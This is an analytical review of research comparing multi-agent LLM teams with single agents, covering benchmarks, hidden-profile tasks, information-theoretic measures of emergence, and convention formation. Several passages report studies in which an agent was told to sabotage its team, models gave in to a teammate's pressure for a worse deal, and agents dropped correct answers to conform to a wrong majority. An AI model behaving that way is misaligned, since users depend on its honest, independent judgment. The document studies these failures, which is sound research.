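Autoresearch, a single-agent system running on the same model, went from 0.998 to 0.9790 in 50 experiments (lower is better). The independent agents reached 0.9833 and the full team 0.9777, so the single agent achieved 94% of the team's improvement and the independent agents 72%. The gap of 0.0013 between the single agent and the full team is within the 0.0015 that Gao and colleagues treat as noise. One of the three full-team runs finished at 0.9795 after 64 experiments, worse than the single agent's result after 50. After 83 experiments, the single agent reached 0.9773.

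The same variation weakens the case for reorganizing teams during a run. A version that started with the full team's own groups and kept them fixed scored 0.9794, within the range of the three full-team runs.

Other comparisons favour the team more clearly. When both systems started from the team's best program, the team lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 in 93 experiments, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. One of the team's seven accepted changes was just a remeasurement of the starting program, but the total gain is far larger than the noise. Each system was run only once from this starting point.

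The best evidence comes from a task that the team and the single agent each attempted three times. Both tried to improve Kermut, an existing program that predicts the effects of mutations, on data about how the coronavirus binds to human cells. With the same number of experiments, the team's predictions reached an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured values, and the single agent's reached 0.809. The difference between the averages is several times the variation between runs. All three team runs also found a useful way to transform the data that no single-agent run found.

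The team used more tokens, though within the same order of magnitude, so its agents could think longer about each experiment. That alone might have led them to the transformation. One way to test whether the separate agents are necessary is to have a single agent use the same number of tokens to draft several proposals, criticize them and run only the best. Where experiments cost much more than tokens, a laboratory might still prefer the team.

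A team can get these benefits with fewer than nine members. In language-model training, one analyst and one experimenting agent matched the full team's score of 0.9777. On a version of the coronavirus task in which agents started without Kermut, this pair reached a correlation of 0.874, while nine agents averaged 0.663 over three runs, fourteen reached 0.506 and the single agent reached 0.593. On the heart-channel task, nine agents did better than two, scoring 0.867 to 0.780. Most of these scores again come from single runs, but the seven additional agents brought no measurable gain on two of the three tasks.

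## Experiments that compare a team with its best member

A team can beat its members' average just by letting its strongest member answer every question, so comparing the team with that member working alone is more informative.

Pappu, El and colleagues compared teams with their best member in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. For each of five benchmarks, they gave 100 questions to a team of four models of unequal ability (for example GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models first answered alone, then discussed each question and voted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA short factual ones, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) very hard questions from many fields.

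| Benchmark | Members' average | Vote without discussion | Team | Best member | Team with expert named | Routing oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 17.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

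Without a hint about whom to trust, the teams scored 9 to 13 points above their members' average. Copying the best member would have put them 9 to 23 points above that average, and no team without a hint did better than its best member.

### What the 41% gap measures

The teams tested by Pappu, El and colleagues scored 6.3% to 41.1% below the routing oracle, which is right whenever any member is. The paper describes these gaps as shortfalls from the best member. On HLE, the oracle scored 47.5% and the team 28.0%, which is 41.1% lower. The teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so only the MATH-500 gap is too large to attribute easily to chance.

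Both standards can be a little unfair to a team. Researchers often pick the best member using the same test on which they compare it with the team, so its score includes some luck. If four models each have a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the top scorer will get about 65 right on average. The oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses, which no real judge could recognize.

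In another condition, Pappu, El and colleagues told the team which agent had the most expertise on each question, without saying that its answer was correct. On each of four benchmarks, the team's score rose by 7 to 12 points and passed the best member's. These gains aren't evidence of synergy, because the hint came from the answer key and a team that always copied the named agent would have matched the oracle.

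In the benchmark results from Pappu, El and colleagues, teams were on average 13.1 points below the oracle without the hint and 5.9 points below with it, so not knowing whom to trust accounts for more than half of the shortfall. This doesn't really support their conclusion that the main problem is making use of expertise and that finding out who has it matters less.

Discussion also did better than a simple vote on all five benchmarks. On HLE, the vote scored 14%, compared with 29% for GPT-5 alone, because three weaker models could outvote it. After discussion, the team scored 28%. On most benchmarks, discussion brought these unequal teams roughly up to their best member's level, but not beyond it. Copies of one model have no stronger member to learn from, which may be why debate between them so often fails to beat a vote.

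### When one member has the expertise

Three exercises from organizational psychology provide stronger evidence that teams waste expertise. In the NASA Moon Survival task, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness to a crew that has crash-landed on the moon. Lost at Sea is a similar task about a yacht fire, and in Student Body President the team ranks four candidates. Pappu, El and colleagues gave the expert information to one agent in a team of four. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each team's score was the total distance between its ranking and the correct one, so lower scores are better.

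| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one unnamed expert | Team with one named expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Telling the agents who the expert was barely helped in the survival tasks, even though they had instructions to adopt the expert's complete ranking and avoid compromise. Teams of four experts did about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone doesn't explain why the other teams fell short of their expert. An automated search for a better prompt reduced the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The best prompt it found had instructions to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little for the team to discuss. Studies that Pappu, El and colleagues cite found that human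 groups usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The researchers attribute the loss to compromise. In one transcript, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side of the moon and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. To see how common this was, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify the turns in 30 conversations per task. More compromise was correlated with larger losses on the moon task (r = 0.55) and on Student Body President (r = 0.69), and more deference to the expert was correlated with smaller losses. Lost at Sea showed the same tendencies, but not at a statistically significant level.

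These are correlations, so a difficult conversation might produce both more compromise and a worse ranking. Pappu, El and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test models without such training.

Losses also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. Part of this increase probably comes from the voting rule, because one expert has half the votes in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. The same dilution kept the damage small when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team.

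Newer models still often accept a worse answer when a teammate presses for it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on negotiations in which the goal was the highest combined score for both sides. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic always found the best split when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs. When a scripted teammate pressed for a worse split and threatened to leave, they accepted it in 81% of runs. The resulting deals still reached 95% of the best combined score on average.

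### When the decisive facts are split among members

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and each member also knows something that the others don't. The right option becomes clear only when the members combine what they know.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose between three places of safety. West City lies across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill up a driveway or walking trails. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

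1. The river is just below the bridge.
2. A dam upstream is about to release water.
3. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
4. A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

The best member is a very weak standard here, because no member knows enough to choose well alone. It is better to compare the team with a single agent that has all the facts. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, while an agent with all the facts chose correctly 73.3% of the time. The figures for people were 12.5%, 38.5% and 60.4%. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap between the pre-discussion and all-facts scores for people, and about a third of it for the agents.

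Li, Naito and Shirado then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models. Teams averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, scored 67.1%, while a single agent using the same model scored 98.1% with all the facts.

The teams failed mostly because agents didn't share what they knew, rather than because they reasoned poorly. On 18 of the tasks, making every agent reveal all its facts at the start raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6%. When each agent instead had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, GPT-4.1 teams scored 80.0%. The gains might be smaller on the full benchmark, because the starting scores on these 18 tasks were unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, started at 17.3% on them, compared with 55.0% on all 65. Under this milder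 rule, it scored 72.7% on the 18 tasks, well above its starting score on the full set.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test of the company's own models. Groups of four chose between two options in decisions about hiring, investment or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. If each member had voted by tossing a coin, the better option would have won a majority, at least three votes, 31% of the time. The weakest groups therefore did worse than chance, as one would expect if they relied on the misleading facts that all members had.

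Wu and colleagues found that other recent models also handle this problem well. In their information-sharing tasks, a scripted teammate holds the decisive fact without recognizing its importance, and the tested model has to ask for it. The flagship models passed 88% of these tests, and open-weight models (those anyone can download) passed 30%. They counted only tasks that a model could solve alone with all the facts, so the failures reflect poor teamwork more than weak reasoning. But they tested one model at a time with scripted partners, so the results don't show how a whole team of such models would perform.

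Better sharing reduces the harm from splitting up the facts, but Mythos 5 groups still scored lower than one agent that had all of them. For tasks like these, a team makes sense mainly when no single agent can have access to all the facts or read them all.

### Teams that learn how to organize themselves

The strongest evidence that a team can exceed its best member comes from *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues built a team for mathematics and physics from o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and a team for knowledge and logic from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1. The mathematics team learned from 15 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, and the knowledge team from 25 GPQA questions. The process had six steps:

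1. The team attempts a training problem with a simple procedure, in which the members answer separately, exchange views for two rounds and vote.
2. One member reviews the transcript and proposes up to three new strategies, which can change the roles, the phases of the conversation or the way the team reaches its answer. The team tries them out, and this cycle runs six times.
3. If a strategy solves the problem, the team tries it on five other training problems.
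4. A separate copy of the reviewing model rejects strategies that contain answers or facts from particular problems.
5. The researchers select up to ten strategies that complement one another on the training problems, and freeze them.
6. On a new problem, the team runs every strategy and writes up a solution for each. One of the team's own models then acts as judge, checks the solutions for errors and picks an answer.

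One strategy assigns an agent to look for mistakes if the team agrees early. In another, o3-mini and Claude recheck disputed steps in DeepSeek's solution without DeepSeek in the conversation.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over five mathematics and physics benchmarks and three knowledge and logic benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member, one answer | 48.8 | 65.9 |
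| Best member, five passes of self-reflection | 53.2 | 71.4 |
| Best member, vote over ten answers | 55.4 | 67.5 |
| Linearization (one model plays every role) | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Three copies of one model, learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Different models, starting procedure | 54.1 | 69.6 |
| Different models, Mixture of Agents | 57.3 | 71.2 |
| Self-organizing team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Routing oracle | 59.0 | 79.6 |

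### How much one model can recover

In mathematics and physics, the team scored 17.9 points more than a single answer from its best member. A vote over ten answers recovered 6.6 of these points. Linearization, in which one model uses the same strategies as the team on about the same budget, recovered 9.9 points (55%), leaving a gap of 8.0 points.

Those 8.0 points seem to depend on having different models. Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies scored 56.0%, less than one o3-mini playing all the roles in turn, so separate agents added nothing by themselves. The different models scored only 54.1% with the starting procedure, so they weren't enough by themselves either. But that score came from a single conversation, while the finished team held up to ten and had a judge choose between the results. Running the starting procedure ten times with the same judge would show how much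 the learning contributed.

The team's lead over linearization ranged from zero on HMMT to 17.5 points on AIME 2025. It was 10.7 points on AIME 2024, 8.8 on physics and 2.7 on AIME 2026. The physics figure overstates the team's advantage, because linearization used o3-mini throughout, although Claude Sonnet 4 was the better model for physics. A single answer from Claude scored 71.1% on physics, while linearization with o3-mini scored 68.4%. With self-reflection, Claude scored 72.2%, only 5.0 points below the team.

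In knowledge and logic, linearization recovered 6.2 of the 6.9 points the team gained. The team's remaining lead of 0.7 points is negligible, and on MMLU-Pro linearization scored higher than the team (84.0% to 82.4%).

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues give no token counts, so readers can't check how closely linearization matched the team's budget. The vote uses ten answers, the same as the number of solutions the judge sees, but the team does more work to produce its solutions. The ten mathematics strategies involve 68 turns of discussion, plus the first answers, the written solutions and the judge's decision.

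### A routing oracle with more answers

The mathematics and physics team also beat the routing oracle, by 66.7% to 59.0%. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues take this as evidence that teams find solutions "their members could not reach independently". But their oracle draws on only one answer from each of the three members, while the team produces up to ten solutions. If each member has a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them succeeds 49% of the time with one attempt each, and 99.9% of the time with ten independent attempts each.

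Drawing more answers, even from a single model, can greatly raise the chance that at least one is right. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five answers per programming problem from one Qwen model. The first answer was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 84.1% of the time. A fair oracle to compare with the self-organizing team would therefore choose from at least as many independent answers as the team generates. The paper on that team and its appendices contain no such comparison.

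A single model can beat this oracle too. Linearization beat it on three of the five benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a vote over ten of o3-mini's answers scored 75.8%, against the oracle's 73.3%.

Some transcripts do show agents building on one another's work. On one AIME 2026 problem, all three models failed at first. Then o3-mini checked the leading solution and found that it gave a length of 1.4, where the problem required a whole number. Claude derived the missing condition, and DeepSeek confirmed that 245 was the smallest answer that met it. Hu calls this repair, as opposed to selection, which can only pick from existing answers. A few chosen transcripts can't show how often repair happens, or how often the same model would have found the answer on another attempt.

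### Small tests and reasoning effort

The competition benchmarks are very small. AIME has 30 problems a year, and only 15 of the 2024 problems were left for testing after training, so each was worth 6.7 points. The team's lead over linearization is between one and two problems on AIME 2024, about five on AIME 2025 and one on AIME 2026. The scores are averages of three runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but can't make up for having so few problems.

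The models were also much weaker than the strongest available in 2026. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues chose them because stronger models solve nearly everything on several of these benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure a gain. The results may therefore not hold for current models on harder problems.

A more serious doubt concerns o3-mini's reasoning effort, which users can set to low, medium or high. The paper doesn't state which setting the experiments used. The team's best member on AIME 2024 was o3-mini, which scored 64.4%. OpenAI reports 83.6% for o3-mini on the same competition at high effort, almost the same as the team's 84.7%. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, measured 86.5% for o3-mini over eight runs of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The self-organizing team scored only 60.8% on the 2025 problems.

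These figures come from different prompts, and OpenAI's figure isn't limited to the same 15 problems. Still, they suggest that changing one setting on one model might achieve as much as the team did. Rerunning the team, its best member and linearization with o3-mini at high effort would settle this.

### When correct reasoning is easy to recognize

The mathematics and physics team gained much more than the knowledge and logic team. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues attribute the difference to demonstrability, a term from organizational psychology for how easily people can tell correct reasoning from incorrect. When a correct argument is easy to recognize, the member who makes it can persuade the other members and the judge. Otherwise the team may find the right answer and then discard it, as the knowledge and logic team often did.

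To measure demonstrability, they showed ten other models pairs of solutions from the team, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Across the eight benchmarks, the team's gain over its best member tended to be larger on benchmarks with higher demonstrability (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.005). The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark.

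However, the scores were low. Guessing would give 0.5, and six of the eight benchmarks fell between 0.517 and 0.559. Only AIME 2026 was clearly higher, at 0.687. On physics the score was 0.423, so the panel preferred the wrong solution more often than the right one. The panel consisted of small or old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 4B, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well the team's own judge could recognize correct solutions.

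Other explanations also fit the pattern. A team can gain more where its best member leaves more problems unsolved, and the rank correlation between this room for improvement and the team's gain is 0.76. The rank correlation with demonstrability is also much weaker when the gain is measured against linearization, at 0.49, which could easily be chance with eight benchmarks. So recognizable reasoning may help any system that generates many solutions and chooses between them, including a single model.

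Hu's programming experiment supports this more general role. Always choosing the best of five answers from one model would have gained 11.7 points over using the first answer. Having the same model read the five programs and pick one gained 3.5 points, while selecting by their results on the problems' public tests gained 8.1. On GPQA, which has no such tests, letting a model choose between the answers lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

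## Statistical measures of emergence in group behaviour

A score measures how well a team did but not whether its members' actions fitted together. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed judging emergence by looking for synergistic information in the members' actions about an outcome that matters for the task. This is separate from strong synergy, which is judged by scores.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

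Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty, so a witness who always reports the toss correctly provides one bit of information about it. A witness who answers at random provides none.

Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome depends on the digits. The table shows how many bits of information the digits provide about the outcome in three simple cases.

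| Case | First digit alone | Second digit alone | Both digits | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents always write the same digit, and the outcome is that digit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| The digits are independent, and the outcome is the first one | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| The digits are independent, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

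The rule in the last row is known as the exclusive-or.

Most real cases mix these types. Partial information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The left side is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the behaviour of both agents, X₁ and X₂. Red is the information about Y that can be obtained from either agent alone, Un₁ is the information that only the first agent provides, Un₂ is the information that only the second provides, and Syn is the information that requires both agents together.

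Researchers can estimate from data both the total and the information each agent provides alone, which is Red + Un₁ for the first agent and Red + Un₂ for the second. These three equations have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the unknowns separately. A common choice, minimum mutual information (MMI), sets Red to the smaller of the two amounts that the agents provide alone.

Different definitions of synergy can give different values for the same system. Suppose an outcome is 1 only if two random binary digits are both 1. Together the digits provide 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each alone provides 0.31. With MMI, the redundancy is 0.31 bits and the synergy is 0.50. Riedl and Rosas also describe a measure that counts only the information about the outcome that could be disclosed without revealing anything about either digit, which gives a synergy of 0.31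 bits. They accept that no definition is best for every purpose.

### Tests of emergence and a false alarm

Riedl and Rosas describe three tests that researchers can apply to a group over time. The most rigorous, the *unique information criterion*, tests whether a feature of the whole group carries information about the group's future that the individual members don't. It is hard to use because it requires complete statistics on how all the members behave. The other two tests are simpler. *Emergence capacity* takes two agents' current actions as the sources and both agents' next actions as the outcome, and positive synergy counts as a pass. Researchers usually repeat this for every pair and take the median.

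The *practical criterion* uses a quantity V that describes the whole group, such as its total error:

Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − [I(X₁(t); V(t+1)) + … + I(Xₙ(t); V(t+1))]

The first term measures how much information the group's state in round t provides about its state in the next round. The bracket adds up the information that each of the n agents' actions, X₁ to Xₙ, provides separately about that next state. A positive Ψ means that the group's state predicts the next state better than the sum of these separate contributions. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits, it subtracts 2 bits.

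A positive result also does not show that the agents interacted. In a hypothetical series of two-round games, two agents each toss a coin to choose 0 or 1 and write that digit in both rounds, without seeing each other's digits. The first-round digits provide two bits of information about the second round, one from each agent. MMI counts one of these bits as redundant and the other as synergy. If V is the sum of the digits, Ψ is 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 bits. Both of the simpler tests are therefore positive, although each agent only repeated its own digit.

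Riedl and Rosas recommend testing any calculation on simple cases with known answers, including one like this. They also recommend comparing results with a null model, meaning data with the coordination in question removed. The outcome of that comparison depends heavily on exactly what the null model removes.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied the two simpler tests to a guessing game that psychologists had developed for human groups. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many are playing or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

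Suppose the target is 203 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They guess 25 (sum 250, too high), 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too low), 21 (210, too high), 19 and then 20 (190 and 200, both too low). Now they are stuck, because ten guesses of 20 are too low and ten guesses of 21 are too high. To succeed, three agents have to say 21 while seven say 20.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The *persona* prompt added an identity for each agent. The third prompt kept the personas and asked agents to think about what the others might guess. It suggested that some might be "guessing higher or lower" and told agents to complement them, which nearly tells them the solution. No groups received this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the two.

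Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. On the practical criterion, only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for emergence comes from pooling the groups, whose scores tended to be slightly higher than those of shuffled versions of their data. This held for all three prompts, though the evidence was weakest for the third (p = 0.02).

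The emergence capacity results changed with the null model. Riedl first sorted guesses into two categories, low and high, and then repeated the analysis with three. Before comparing the three-category data with shuffled data, Riedl removed either steady trends in each agent's guesses or the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically halve the range.

| Emergence capacity, GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
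|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing individually, two categories | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value, three categories, trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value, three categories, simulated halving removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The first two prompts pass the test in the second row but fail the one in the last row, while the third prompt does the reverse. Riedl considers the last test stricter because it removes what agents would do without any coordination. That is reasonable, and the false alarm above shows why such a control matters. It also means that much of the apparent synergy under the first two prompts may come from agents separately following the same feedback. The evidence for the third prompt is then a single p-value of 0.025 among many tests.

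Riedl found a clearer difference between the prompts by measuring how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses had detectable predictive power under the third prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but not under the first two. A third agent's guess added nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so groups given this prompt became more predictable mainly because their agents aligned with one another.

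### Results with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table gives success rates in percent and the prompts under which the typical group scored significantly above its null model.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and "others" | Passed emergence capacity | Passed practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 | Persona | Plain |
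| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 | Persona | All three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 | Plain, "others" | Persona, "others" |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 | All three | Persona, "others" |

The two tests often identify different groups as emergent. Llama 3.1 8B passed each test under one prompt even though most of its groups failed the task, so synergistic information doesn't imply competence. Personas raised the success rates of Gemini and Qwen by 15 and 20 points, but adding the instruction to think about others raised success further only for the larger Llama. Qwen agents sometimes reasoned in circles about the others' guesses until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

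With GPT-4.1, neither the particular personas in a group nor their variety made a detectable difference. Riedl suggests that agents need some marker to distinguish themselves from one another, but that its content hardly matters.

### Does synergy help a group succeed?

The relationship between synergy and success is difficult to measure because a game ends when the group finds the number. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns, so synergy can seem to be associated with failure. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished before then, and Riedl reweighted the remaining groups to compensate.

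Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy increased the effect of synergy on the odds of success by 27%, and vice versa. This fits the example with the target of 203, where all the agents have to aim for the same total but some have to choose 20 and others 21.

The finding is plausible but preliminary, because it comes from one regression on one task and Riedl randomized the prompts, not the synergy. In a further analysis, the third prompt seemed to raise success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the confidence interval just included zero.

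### Pairs, small samples and the choice of parts

A complete decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers analyse pairs of agents as a proxy for the whole group. A group of ten has 45 pairs. However, pairs can miss synergy that involves more agents. Suppose three agents each write a random digit and the outcome is whether the sum is odd. Knowing any two digits doesn't help predict the outcome, but all three determine it, so a test of pairs would find no synergy. The practical criterion can detect such patterns, but it misses them when the agents also share a lot of information.

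Small samples push the estimates upwards, because chance patterns in scarce data look like information. With two categories of guess, a pair of agents has four possible current states and four possible next states, which makes 16 combinations. With three categories, there are 81. A ten-round game contains only nine transitions between rounds. Riedl used several standard corrections, but synergy is what remains after subtracting other uncertain estimates, so their errors accumulate.

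Riedl and Rosas acknowledge these problems and want researchers to report their choices, including the definition of redundancy, the null model and at least one alternative to each. They also warn that synergistic behaviour doesn't prove that a complex mechanism produced it. For evidence on agent teams, their paper relies on Riedl's own experiment, so other researchers still need to test the approach on other tasks.

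### Agreement without a right answer

Several other studies of emergence concern agreement, a much simpler kind of order. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary letters as its "opinion". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and it attracted attention that August because some groups had as many as 1,000 agents.

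For nearly all the models, one formula described the chance that an agent picks the first option:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β is the "majority force", the strength of an agent's tendency to follow the majority. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, which leaves the split roughly as it was, much like the urn model of debate. With β = 3, the next agent chooses it about 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

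For a group of N agents to reach full agreement quickly, β has to exceed about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β fell as groups grew, which limited how many agents could agree quickly. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-4 Turbo was run only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024.

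This kind of agreement is nearly the opposite of synergy. Once all the agents agree, one agent's opinion reveals all the others, so the information is redundant. There is also no task outcome that the information could help predict. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said the results don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. Following the majority can even do harm. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that members of the same team tested models that judged simple images perfectly alone, and found that they often gave wrong answers after reading that a group had given wrong answers.

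### Conventions that no single agent seems to prefer

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave agents a reason to coordinate. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each named one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its prompt mentioned only one other player. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

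Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with empty memories showed no preference. Given the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time at first, which is consistent with chance. By the third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, and its groups then favoured M.

The researchers' data show that the individual model does have a bias, which appears only once it has a history, although they describe the bias as collective and not individual. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of one agent could find this imbalance if it covered different histories.

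Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded a single model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate groups of various sizes. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where it had none. Llama, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Group behaviour can therefore follow from what single agents do even when a single test of one agent would not predict it.

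### The training-data objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. Language models were probably trained on the literature on coordination games, so they may be reproducing its findings. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes later matches more likely.

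They argue that a convincing test would need either a completely new game from which we could still learn something about human behaviour, or strict control over the training data, both of which are hard to achieve.

The original researchers defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked models whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. They also argue that agents that stuck with their first successful letter would prevent general agreement, since different pairs would stick with different letters. And a memorized ending doesn't explain why a few stubborn agents can overturn an established convention. The share of stubborn agents required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the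 letter.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing an outcome they had read about, but it doesn't show where their habits come from. In one set of tests, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, and training may well have taught them to do so. Simple simulated agents without a language model also reach agreement in this game at a similar pace. A convention is therefore weak evidence of any special ability, whether or not the models recognize the game.

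### What the measures add to performance tests

Measures of behaviour can reveal differences that do not appear in scores. Riedl's GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts, but only the third prompt made their next error predictable from a few members' guesses. Such differences could matter for reliability. Riedl and Rosas argue that a group that depends on synergy can fail when one member fails, while redundancy lets the others compensate. The measures also apply to tasks that no single agent can attempt, which have no solo score for comparison.

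Statistical measures of emergence can't show that a team is more capable than one agent. In Riedl's game, a single agent that could name the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. With Gemini, the most successful of the four additional models, at least a quarter of the ten-agent groups never found their target.

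## Large agent groups on real tasks

Developers now run dozens or hundreds of agents on open-ended work, such as looking for security flaws or building software. Anthropic predicts that agents that specialize and coordinate will eventually outperform uncoordinated search, while Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capabilities (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, where a fair comparison is harder to arrange than on an exam.

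### A search for software flaws

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview and had identical prompts. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could divide up the work. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

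The coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Coordination may not explain the whole difference, because the coordinating agents also used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
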